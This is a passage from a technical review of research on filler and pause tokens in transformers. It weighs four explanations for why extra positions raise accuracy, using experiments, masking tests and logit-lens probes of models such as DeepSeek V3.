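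London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on parity, with extra training signals for the gates. In a two-layer model, the answer can't depend on results that the pause positions exchange. The pause positions have no results to exchange until after the first layer, and the answer position would need a third layer to get anything they read in the second.

Parity also shows how averaging weakens a result. If a head collects all n gates with equal weight, it returns 1/n when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. For a string of 300 bits, the answer then depends on distinguishing 1/300 from 0. A wide enough feed-forward block could avoid this by computing all n gates at the answer position, since the gates depend only on how many bits are 1.

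### Why extra positions don't add depth

Each layer can use only the previous layer's output, so the number of layers limits the length of a chain of dependent steps, even if every step happens at a different position. London and Kanade prove that for any depth, there is a greater depth at which transformers can compute more functions, even when both the shallower and deeper transformers have polynomially many pause tokens.

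Written reasoning is different because each token the model writes becomes input to its first layer. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal get extra depth without written steps by running the same block of layers repeatedly.

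Extra positions can still help with some serial problems by letting the network do more work in parallel and use fewer layers in sequence. To find the last letter of Haryana's capital, a network could find the last letter of every Indian state capital at separate positions while it works out which capital it needs. It then only has to select one of the letters. This works when the first step has few possible results, but it takes much more computation over several steps because the possible combinations multiply.

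### Four explanations for a benefit

Accuracy could rise with extra positions for at least four reasons:

- **Less interference.** Each vector holds fewer active features.
- **Another run of the same circuits.** Two lookups may need the same circuit, which can run only once at each position.
- **Exchange.** Later positions build on what earlier ones have found.
- **Repeated reading of the question.** Each position after the question can read all of it and may pick up something that other positions missed.

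These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | One subtask | Many unrelated subtasks | Serial chain | Wider model | No attention among extra positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less interference | Little gain | Gain grows with the number of subtasks | Little gain | Gain shrinks | Gain remains |
| Another run | No gain | Gain if they need the same circuit | No gain | Gain remains | Gain remains |
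| Exchange | Gain only if it has dependent parts | Little gain | Possible gain, within the depth limit | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Repeated reading | Gain | Gain | Gain, mostly in the first step | Gain remains | Most of the gain remains |

Another run through the layers doesn't help with a chain that needs the same circuit twice, such as finding someone's mother's mother. If the circuit ends at layer 20, the first result isn't available at any position until then, and no later layer contains the circuit for the second step. Exchanging information between positions doesn't add layers, but it lets a new position continue the chain with a vector that holds less other information, or combine results from several earlier positions.

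If the gain comes from repeated reading, it should depend on how hard the question is to read, so a long question with one subtask could benefit as much as a short question with four subtasks. Brauer and colleagues' measurements in DeepSeek V3 are consistent with both repeated reading and exchange. With fillers, the answer position's direct attention to the question at layer 40 fell from 15.8% to between 3% and 4%. In the middle layers, 5% to 12% of the fillers' attention went to the question. At layer 40, about 19% to 23% of the later fillers' attention went to earlier fillers.

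The prediction for a wider model is less clear than it appears in the table, because widening a transformer usually also adds neurons and attention heads. The extra neurons could hold a second copy of a circuit, which would reduce the need to run the circuit again. A proper test would therefore widen only the residual stream.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

The toy experiment sketched earlier could cover, for example, every combination of one to eight subtasks and one to eight working positions. In half of the networks, a mask would prevent the working positions from attending to one another in any layer. In a transformer where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, this mask also blocks indirect routes, because the question comes before all the working positions and so can't pass results between them.

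If interference causes the errors, accuracy should depend mainly on the number of subtasks per position. A model should then do eight subtasks spread over four positions about as accurately as two at one position, or as eight at one position with a residual stream four times as wide, apart from any accuracy lost in collecting more results. Comparing subtasks of the same kind with subtasks of different kinds would show whether subtasks compete for a shared circuit.

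The answer position shouldn't be able to read the question directly, since it could then do some of the work itself. The network might also start on the subtasks while reading the question. Putting the operation after the numbers it applies to could prevent this, so that no subtask can start before the end of the question. A final token could specify a single result for the network to output, which would separate errors in the subtasks from errors in collecting several results.

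The mask is best applied from the start of training, because if it is added to a finished model, a drop in accuracy may only mean that the model had come to rely on connections it could have done without. The mask should also leave the first token readable, since many heads attend strongly to it regardless of the text. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, restricted attention in chosen layers and found that blocking access to the first token severely harmed performance. The study also used a gentler method that removes only the information specific to the current input.

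### What masks have shown so far

The closest published test seems to be the one by Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to multiply two four-digit numbers without written reasoning, with about 100 filler tokens before the answer. They then blocked some of the fillers' attention in the finished model. These are the results for fillers that count upwards from 1, with no worked examples in the prompt:

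| What the fillers could not read | Accuracy without fillers | With fillers, no mask | With fillers and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other fillers | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Everything before the fillers | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |

When the fillers couldn't attend to one another, about 70% of the gain remained. The 2.7-point drop is only 1.2 standard errors for 1,000 problems if the two runs are independent. The unmasked accuracies, which should be the same in every row, differ by even more. Exchange between fillers therefore explains little, if any, of the gain here.

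The gain also survived when the fillers couldn't attend to anything before them, so it isn't clear support for premise 5. Fillers without access to the question can't do any of its subtasks, so none of the four explanations accounts for the gain in that case. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the fillers may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the shift in positions may matter. An experiment with extra positions therefore needs a control in which those positions can't attend to the question. When the prompt contained ten worked examples and the fillers were random numbers, the unmasked gain in the test of exchange was only 0.8 points, too small to show what effect a mask has.

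Claude Opus 4.5 behaved differently in a simpler test that needs no access to the model's internals. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its accuracy on the multiplications from 71.8% to 80.7%. Putting the same fillers before the question, where they couldn't attend to it, raised accuracy only to 73.4%. On multi-step arithmetic, fillers after the question raised accuracy by 6.7 points, and fillers before it lowered accuracy by 1.6. This suggests that the fillers do have to attend to the question in this model. But moving them also changes the distance between question and answer, which a mask would not.

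Multiplication is also a poor test of premise 5, because it mixes independent and dependent work. Two four-digit numbers have 16 products of single digits, which a network can calculate separately, but adding them up involves carries that depend on one another. Baherwani and colleagues came closer to varying the number of subtasks when they told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" instead of the product if the product was odd. With fillers, it did so for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5%, and its accuracy on the other multiplications didn't fall. They didn't test the odd-or-even check on its own, so fillers might have helped it just as much without a competing task.

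## Do models trained with extra positions use them for parallel work?

The masking tests added fillers to models that were already trained. A model trained with extra positions can learn to use them, and researchers can choose a task with independent parts.

### Pause tokens in ordinary language models

In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave language models a pause token, a filler token with its own learned vector. During pretraining, the long first stage on general text, they inserted pauses at random into 10% of the positions and did not train the model to predict them. During finetuning, the shorter stage on one task, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the prompt and the answer and ignored the model's output until the last pause.

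These are the scores of their model with 1 billion parameters, using whichever number of pauses worked better:

| Benchmark | No pauses | Pauses only in pretraining | Pauses only in finetuning | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
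| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Adding pauses in both pretraining and finetuning raised eight of the nine scores, but only SQuAD and CommonSenseQA improved by more than four points. The gain on GSM8k is about as large as the spread between finetuning runs. Adding pauses only in pretraining did little for SQuAD, so most of that gain depends on the pauses being present when the model answers. Adding them only in finetuning helped less and sometimes hurt. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to finish its calculations quickly, and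 that finetuning can't easily undo this.

SQuAD questions ask for a phrase from a given passage, so they mostly require finding the right place in the text. The extra positions helped little on GSM8k problems, which need several steps of arithmetic. This pattern fits repeated reading better than the other three explanations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra positions let the model spread its attention more finely over the passage. But they didn't vary the number of subtasks or block attention between pauses, so less interference, another run of the same circuits, and exchange all remain possible.

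Putting the pauses before the prompt lowered the SQuAD score from 55.9% to 44.0% but made almost no difference on CommonSenseQA. In Claude Opus 4.5, fillers moved to the front could not attend to the question. The pauses could, because the finetuned models attended to the whole prompt in both directions.

The experiments varied width only by changing model size. The smaller model, with 130 million parameters, had 768 dimensions instead of 2,048. If pauses relieved crowding, this narrower model should have gained more from them, but it improved on only six benchmarks and not on SQuAD. It also had half as many layers and fewer than half as many attention heads, so the weaker result may not be due to width. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had learned too few different calculations to fill the extra positions.

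They also argue that pauses are an efficient way to use more computation. For a prompt of 100 tokens, 10 pauses take about as much computation as two extra layers in this 24-layer model. They doubt that two layers would have raised the SQuAD score as much, but they didn't train such a model. The best SQuAD score took 50 pauses, which by the same calculation use as much computation as 12 layers.

### A proof that assumes a limit per position

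In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues describe tasks for which pauses should help. The input consists of L items, and the task applies the same operation ∘ to N pairs of them and then combines the results:

$$f(v_1, \dots, v_L) = g\big(v_{i_1} \circ v_{j_1},\; \dots,\; v_{i_N} \circ v_{j_N}\big)$$

For example, a multiple-choice question might have four options and five pieces of evidence. Comparing every option with every piece takes 20 operations, but there are only nine items. The theorem concerns a transformer with two layers and rests on these assumptions:

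1. Each vector holds exactly one item and its position.
2. In each layer, each position either performs one operation or combines all the results.
3. The attention weights can specify many more pairs than the input has items.

The first layer then has to do all the operations, because the second has to combine their results. Without pauses, the nine positions can do only nine of the 20 comparisons, but adding 11 pauses gives enough positions to do them all. Each working position reads the input and the last layer collects the results, so the working positions don't need to exchange anything, as premise 5 requires.

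The proof doesn't show that real positions have such a limit, because the first two assumptions impose it. Goyal and colleagues say that the argument depends mainly on these assumptions. They add that without the first one, a vector could hold several results, and a deeper network could then do the operations in successive layers at the existing positions. In the example, three layers would be enough for the 20 comparisons.

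Goyal and colleagues base the second assumption on the number of attention heads, since selecting a pair takes two heads, so it doesn't rest on interference either. By that count, their larger model, with 32 heads per layer, could select 16 pairs at each position. The theorem allows a feed-forward block only one comparison, so it doesn't address whether the block could carry out all 16 without interference between them.

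Later work on pause tokens has focused more on where and when to use them. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) compares four ways of placing the tokens within the answer during finetuning. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) adapts the amount of extra computation within a fixed budget of parallel steps. It describes pauses as adding width, meaning more input positions rather than a wider residual stream.

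### A task with independent parts

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* used tasks with a known structure. In the main task, 3SUM, the network receives a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. For example, 75, 22 and 13 match because the first digits and the second digits each add up to 10, which counts as zero when the carry is dropped.

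The network can split this work by pairs of inputs. Each dot adds one pair and, in the next layer, checks whether any third input brings the sum to zero. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match. No dot uses another dot's result, so this method requires distribution and collection but no exchange.

The researchers trained small transformers with 4 layers and a width of 384. When the list had 6 inputs of three digits each, the networks learned the task with or without dots. With 12 inputs, they reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, a score the researchers call near random. The networks without dots were trained for five times as many passes through the data as those with dots.

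Twelve inputs form 66 pairs. Without dots, a network would have to handle about five or six pairs at each of the 12 input positions, unless it found a better method. That could crowd the vectors, or it could exceed what the attention heads can select at one position. Either less interference or another run of the same circuits could therefore explain the result.

The researchers also varied the number of digits and found that, with 8 inputs, dots helped only when each input had at least six digits. Adding digits keeps the number of pairs at 28, but each sum takes more room. This fits the interference explanation, although longer inputs also make each sum harder to calculate. Testing a wider network on the same problems could have separated these two effects, but all the networks had the same width.

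The second task, 2SUM-Transform, asks how many pairs add up to zero. The network first sees a disguised version of the inputs, with every digit shifted by some amount, and learns which of ten sets of shifts applies only at the end. It therefore can't do the work while reading. The best of five training runs for each format gave these results:

| What stands between question and answer | Accuracy |
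|---|---|
| Worked solution | 95.1% |
| Fillers | 93.6% |
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 63% |

The fillers here repeated the disguised inputs, with a dot after each one, so the network could recover each number next to its copy. The fillers may therefore have helped by letting the network read the inputs again. They may also have helped by letting it exchange information between positions, because the simplest way to find pairs afterwards is to compare the numbers at these positions.

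### What the dots contained

The researchers tested whether the dots in 3SUM carried useful results by freezing all of a trained network except its last attention layer, then retraining that layer to give the answer with only some of the dots available. The network had learned the task with 14 inputs and 184 dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of them, about 110, were available. A list of 14 inputs has 91 pairs, so this roughly fits what we would expect if each dot handled one pair and some were redundant.

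The retrained layer might have done some of the work itself. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with one-digit inputs, which a network can solve without dots. With these inputs, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy, so the retrained layer doesn't always need many positions. But the control was also an easier problem, and it doesn't show how much the layer contributed on the harder one.

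The test suggests that useful information is spread over many dots, which supports premise 4, but it doesn't identify which dot handled which pair. The dots could also attend to one another, so the networks might have learned a method that passes information between them.

### Why the worked examples had to be parallel

Networks trained only on sequences with dots stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 inputs in all three runs. The networks had the extra vectors but didn't learn to use them. In the successful runs, half of the training sequences had a written solution in place of the dots. This solution listed the sum of each pair in a fixed order, replacing the sum with a third input's name wherever that input completed it.

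Each entry in such a solution depends only on the question, so a network can learn to calculate one pair at each position and do the same when that position holds a dot. Training on dots alone gives the network feedback on its final answer, but not on which pair to calculate at each dot.

A different kind of worked example didn't help. It checked the first digits of three inputs, then their second digits only if the first added up to zero. Later steps therefore depended on earlier results, which the network could read from the written solution but not from dots. In eight of nine runs, networks trained on these examples did no better with dots than without. The ninth exceeded 95% with 10 inputs, but it still reached 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it probably made little use of them.

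This also complicates the comparison with networks that had no dots. At 12 inputs, those networks trained only on questions and answers, while the networks with dots also saw worked solutions. The researchers chose the training data that gave the best result without dots, but some of the gap may still exist because training failed to find a solution that would fit in 384 dimensions.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers whose heads each read a single position can't compute parity with any polynomial number of dots. They can compute it by writing out their reasoning, in a length only proportional to the input's. London and Kanade's solution with pause tokens doesn't contradict this, because the heads in their transformers average over many positions and so can count. In the 2025 paper's experiments, dots also didn't help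 transformers learn parity for longer inputs.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* also noted that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from fillers. Brauer and colleagues have since found gains in language models without special training on fillers.

### Extra streams where the network puts them

*Thoughtbubbles* (Liu, Murty and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which adds residual streams inside the network instead of tokens in the text. Each stream has a score between 0 and 1. At three places in the early layers, the network calculates how useful it would be to keep each stream and how useful it would be to copy, or fork, it. It carries out the highest-scoring options up to a fixed limit, but always keeps the original stream.

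A fork starts as a copy of its parent plus a learned vector that marks it as a fork. Streams with low scores have less influence on attention and receive smaller updates, so training favors high scores for useful streams. After the last layer, the network averages the predictions of each token's streams, weighted by score. Training uses only ordinary next-token prediction, so nobody has to decide where the extra positions go.

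To test whether extra computation alone explained the benefit, Liu and colleagues also trained networks that made three or five streams from every token before the first layer. These streams could attend to one another. The table shows results for models with 772 million parameters trained on web text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Streams for 512 tokens | Perplexity | LAMBADA |
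|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 512 | 21.22 | 23.9 |
| Three streams per token | 1,536 | 21.20 | 22.8 |
| Five streams per token | 2,560 | 20.90 | 19.9 |
| Forking, up to twice as many streams | 1,024 | 20.19 | 27.9 |
| Forking, up to four times as many | 2,048 | 19.74 | 29.4 |

Five streams per token lowered perplexity by only 1.5%, while forking lowered it by 7% with fewer streams. But on a test of grammar, plain copies did better than forking in several of the comparisons.

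The plain copies had more room and could reread the context, run every circuit again and exchange results, but none of this was enough to produce a large gain. The copies may have done nearly the same work, which would violate premise 4. Forks differ from their parents from the start, and the network creates them mostly where its next-token prediction is moderately uncertain.

At a larger scale, Liu and colleagues compared forking only with a standard model. With 1.9 billion parameters, the forking model reached a perplexity of 12.68 after 20 billion training tokens, while the standard model reached 15.03 after 40 billion. Each training step took about 40% longer with forking, but the forking model trained on half as many tokens, so it needed less time overall. Both models scored about 31.5% on GSM8K.

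Averaging several predictions can improve a model even if the streams don't divide any work. Liu and colleagues tested a smaller model using only the original stream's prediction. Its loss was 3.21, compared with 3.17 for the full method and 3.27 for a standard model trained on twice as much text, so more than half of the gain over the standard model remained without averaging. The original stream also attended to its forks more than ten times as strongly as to most other tokens, which is consistent with it collecting information from them.

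This doesn't support premise 5 specifically, because a fork can also read other forks to its left. Forking also doesn't relieve crowding immediately, because the copy contains everything that was in the parent. Crowding falls only if later layers add different results to the two streams or erase different parts of them.

On web text, forking with the highest limit lowered perplexity by 5.4% at a width of 768, 6.2% at 1,024 and 7.0% at 1,280. If forking helped mainly by relieving crowding, the gain would probably shrink in wider models. But width again changed only with model size. The wider models were also deeper, so each fork passed through more layers after its creation, which could have increased the gain.

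### Passing on more without adding positions

Models can also gain from better passing between the positions they already have. When a language model writes text, the final residual stream at each position determines the next token, and then only that token enters the first layer at the next position. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, feed the final stream back as well. The input at position t is

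$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the final stream at the previous position and $e_t$ is the vector for the new token. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The token thus determines how much of each dimension gets through.

With feedback, the next position can start from a late layer's result even if the model hasn't written it out. The circuit that found someone's mother could then run again to find the mother's own mother. Feedback could therefore help with serial chains in a way that extra positions can't.

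Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters and a width of 1,536. Training with feedback requires several passes over the same text, so they used it only in the last quarter of pretraining. The table shows the results after instruction tuning for a model that saw 400 billion tokens and used about 1.5 times the usual computation:

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
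|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

The first two columns come from the same weights, so the extra training can't explain the difference between them. Some differences are small given the number of problems. The 3.6-point difference on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, is only about 1.1 standard errors if the two runs are independent. But feedback raised the score on all four tests, with almost no extra work per written token.

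These gains show that passing can limit a model even when its number of positions stays the same. This makes the exchange explanation more plausible for fillers too, but the study didn't use fillers and doesn't show which of the four explanations is right. It also gives no sign that the residual stream was short of room. With feedback, each position starts with a transformed copy of a full stream instead of a single token's vector, and $W^H$ preserves nearly all of the stream's dimensions. If the streams had been badly crowded, this might have made the models worse. But the models may also have learned to clear away what they no longer needed, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare different widths.

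Wang and colleagues varied how many values a model had to track. The prompts assigned 0 or 1 to as many as eight named registers, and the model then had to give the latest value of one. With feedback, a probe could more easily read this value from the early layers, but a single feedback step helped less when the prompt overwrote the registers more often. The researchers caution that the model doesn't necessarily use a value that a probe can read.

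## What do probes find when language models use filler tokens?

Early tests on language models without special training found no benefit from filler. In one of these tests, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a model's written reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning in 100 samples. Newer models do benefit from filler. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Such scores don't show what the model does at the extra positions, so Brauer and colleagues examined the activations of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

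### Four tasks and their gains

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters. Kimi K2 has a trillion and a residual stream of about the same width. The models had to answer four kinds of questions immediately:

- **One-fact addition** takes one lookup: "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"
- **Two-fact addition** takes two independent lookups, as in the tungsten question.
- **Letter position** asks for a letter of a name that the model has to look up, such as the capital of Haryana.
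- **Equations** require no stored facts. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164.

The filler was a row of dots, a count or the alphabet, and each prompt began with five worked examples that also contained filler. These are the scores for filler lengths that worked well:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
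|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% | 72% | not reported | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Letter position | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Kimi K2 received easier equations, so the two models' scores in the last row aren't comparable. Dots, numbers and letters gave similar gains, but scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse on one-fact addition. Filler before the question didn't help. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on letter position and nothing on addition.

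On two-fact addition, counting filler gave DeepSeek V3 a small net gain but changed many answers in both directions. Of 1,500 answers, 135 changed from wrong to right, and the reported significance level implies that roughly 80 to 85 changed from right to wrong.

### Where the numbers appear

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. They ignored all tokens except numbers and recorded how often the top number was exactly the one they were looking for. For the two-fact questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with 10 dots, each number was clearest here:

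| Number | Position | Layer | Examples in which it was the top number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 79% |
| Second addend | One of the dots | 51 | 58% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 89% |

Without filler, the sum was again clearest at the answer position, where the addends were only weakly readable and not separated. Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern with filler.

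The attention measurements described earlier fit these maps. In DeepSeek V3, 70% to 90% of the attention from the answer position went to the instructions and worked examples, with or without filler. Adding filler mainly shifted the remaining attention from the question to the filler tokens.

### Transplanting the contents of the fillers

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on what the fillers contain by replacing part of the *key-value cache*. This cache stores the vectors at every position and layer that later positions read through attention. They ran the model on two questions, a donor and a target, and copied the donor's cache into the target's at the filler positions only.

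In one-fact addition, the two questions shared the number given in the prompt but asked for different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the equations, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave it in 6% of cases.

For two-fact addition, each pair of questions shared one element and differed in the other. The 50 dots and the surrounding label made up 53 filler positions. The researchers assigned a position to an addend if, in at least one layer, the lens found that addend there in more than 15% of examples.

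| Addend that differed | Positions replaced | Ranks gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 assigned to it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 assigned to it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 positions accounted for 93% of the effect on rank for the first addend, and the 16 positions accounted for 85% for the second. On the stricter measure of how often the model gave the donor's answer, the shares were only about 60% and 40%. The remaining positions had almost no effect on that measure, so the answer depends on particular positions. The two sets can overlap because the lens may find the first addend at a position in one example and the second addend at the same position in another.

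The transplants are good evidence of collection. The model had already processed both questions before the swap, so the other fillers couldn't recalculate their contents, and the new number had to reach the answer directly from the replaced positions. The transplants don't test premise 5, because the donor's fillers could exchange information before the swap.

### Do separate positions mean less interference?

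Premise 4 requires different positions to do different work, and both the maps and the transplants support this for two-fact addition. The interference account also requires that the addends interfered with each other when there was no filler. Their weak readings at the answer position are consistent with this, but the way the lens works could produce weak readings without any interference.

The lens counts only the top number at each layer and position. Even if the residual stream held both 74 and 6 perfectly at the same layer and position, the lens would count at most one of them, and it might count neither once the sum appeared there. The maps without filler also cover only the end of the question and the answer position, so there are few positions where the addends could appear separately.

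None of these maps covers the words "tungsten" and "carbon", so they can't rule out that the model looked up each number at those words, before it reached any fillers.

The exact location of the second addend is also uncertain. Most of the analysis used a compressed version of DeepSeek V3 that stores each weight in 4 bits. In a more precise version, the first addend and the sum were clearest at the same positions, but the second addend was clearest four positions later.

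Counting filler is also hard to explain if interference is the main problem. Its tokens are numbers, so they should add number features to the same vectors that hold the addends. Counting should therefore help less than dots, but it helped about as much. In Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, 25 numbers raised accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%, while 25 dots raised it only to 39%. The interference account could still hold if counting provides more room, since a number and the space before it take up two token positions and a dot takes up only one. The model might also keep the filler's numbers in a separate subspace, but then it might be able to keep two addends apart at a single position as well.

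### Why does one lookup gain more than two?

If extra positions relieve competition between lookups, filler tokens should help two-fact addition more than one-fact addition. In DeepSeek V3, they raised the two-fact score by 3 points and the one-fact score by 18. A ceiling effect can't explain this, since the two-fact score stayed far below 100%. Filler tokens multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 2.2 with one lookup and by 1.2 with two.

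DeepSeek V3 gets one-fact questions right 54% of the time without filler and 72% with it. If two-fact questions require two independent, equally difficult lookups, it should get at least 29% (0.54²) of them right without filler and 52% (0.72²) with it. These are lower bounds because squaring the score counts errors in the addition twice. The actual scores were 21% and 24%, so the shortfall grew from 8 points to 28 with filler, when relief from interference should have shrunk it.

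This comparison is rough. The one-fact questions also covered ages and general facts, and the researchers removed facts that the model couldn't reliably recall by itself. The two-fact test used the compressed model, while the one-fact test used the ordinary one. Two-fact questions may also simply be harder, or they may mostly fail at a step that filler doesn't help. One-fact addition also involves some crowding, because the model has to hold the given number along with the one it looks up.

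A fairer test would use the same numbers in both conditions, for example "74 plus the atomic number of carbon" and "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon". The addition would be equally difficult, and only the number of lookups would differ.

### When the model fails to add

Wrong answers can show which step fails. For each question, Brauer and colleagues added up the lens scores from all filler positions in the second half of the layers, after subtracting each token's average over all questions. They then ranked the numbers. These are the results for two-fact addition with 10 dots:

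| Model | Answer | Both addends in the top two | Sum in the top two | Sum in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Right | 34% | 22% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Wrong | 55% | 2% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | Right | 72% | 11% | 46% |
| Kimi K2 | Wrong | 82% | 1% | 14% |

The addends were in the top two more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, partly because the sum no longer competed with them for a place. If the two lookups had disrupted each other, the addends should have been missing more often in the wrong answers. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models find both facts but fail to add them.

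The missing sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lens reads the residual stream through the output layer and so is unlikely to show the right answer when the model is about to give a wrong one. The presence of the addends is more informative, but it shows only that each was the strongest number somewhere. If 75 is almost as strong as 74, the lens still shows the correct addend, 74, even though the addition receives a noisy input.

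A defender of the interference explanation could also argue that the interference occurs during the addition itself, so spreading out the lookups can't reduce it. This would explain why the addends are preserved and why DeepSeek V3 gains little on this task, but the larger gains on other tasks would need a different explanation.

Failed additions seem to have been common even without filler. In the maps without filler, when the model answered wrongly, the addends were still somewhat readable but the sum was missing. This counts against the possibility that filler had already corrected the failed lookups, leaving only questions with failed additions.

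The models failed in a different way on questions about capitals. In DeepSeek V3, the name of the capital was among the top two words in 58% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. In Kimi K2, the figures were 58% and 42%. A failed lookup probably explains some of these errors, but interference from a second lookup can't, because each question requires only one.

### The serial task that gains most

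DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations, more than on any other task, even though each step needs the previous result. Redwood Research also found large gains in the most capable models on questions with two or three dependent lookups. In one of these results, which Brauer and colleagues cite, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-lookup questions from 18% to 34%. Of the four explanations compared earlier, exchange and repeated reading fit such gains better than reduced interference does.

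In the lens maps, the chain of values appears at the answer position when there is no filler, with earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread over the dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. These patterns agree with the theoretical result that filler tokens add positions but not depth.

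The maps average over 500 questions, so they can't show whether each dot handles a different step, as premise 4 requires, or every dot repeats the whole chain.

A defender could point out that the equations are less serial than they look. Each list defines five variables, some of which don't affect the answer. The model reads the definitions before it knows which variable the question is about, so it may calculate several values in advance. After the question, it needs only the relevant values, so positions there could be less crowded. If so, the benefit of filler should grow with the number of irrelevant variables, even when the chain stays the same length. But the benefit should also grow if filler helps by letting the model read the list repeatedly, because a longer list is harder to search. To separate the two explanations, the test would also have to vary the width of the residual stream.

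### Do the fillers need one another?

Brauer and colleagues found that late fillers in DeepSeek V3 attended to earlier ones. They measured this on one-fact addition, which has only one lookup, so the result can't show that the positions for two lookups exchange results, even though it seems to count against premise 5. They also didn't block this attention. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked it in Qwen3-235B, most of the gain on multiplication remained.

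Baherwani and colleagues also studied how Qwen3-235B counts the variables in a piece of code, a task on which lists of animal names helped more as filler than Fibonacci numbers. When they copied the residual streams of the animal names in layers 0 to 30 into a run with Fibonacci numbers, they recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. Copying a single position was not enough. They take this as a sign that the useful signal is spread over the whole filler.

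In early layers, the residual stream still largely reflects the token itself, so copying all the filler streams there is close to replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names. The result shows that the type of filler matters, but it doesn't show that a particular intermediate result is present at several positions, or which positions handle which parts of the computation.

The effect of the filler type also depended on the prompt. On multiplication, the fillers that lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy most with no worked examples raised it most with five or ten. The number of vectors alone doesn't explain this reversal.

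### What the logit lens can miss

The logit lens detects only content that lines up with the model's output tokens. It misses directions that don't affect the output layer and calculations in the attention pattern. Brauer and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with the Jacobian lens and found the numbers at the same layers and positions, at rates within two percentage points of those from the logit lens. But the Jacobian lens also reads through the output layer, so it has similar limitations.

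The combined logit lens scores cover only layers 30 to 60 because the logit lens works poorly in early layers. If DeepSeek V3 looks up atomic numbers before layer 30, the scores show where the results are later but not where the lookups happened.

The study's highest recovery rates, 82% to 94%, depend on a second language model that interpreted the top 50 tokens and could use element names as clues. When the researchers replaced both addends in the list with random numbers, this model still identified the correct pair in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2. The direct readings in the tables above don't have this problem.

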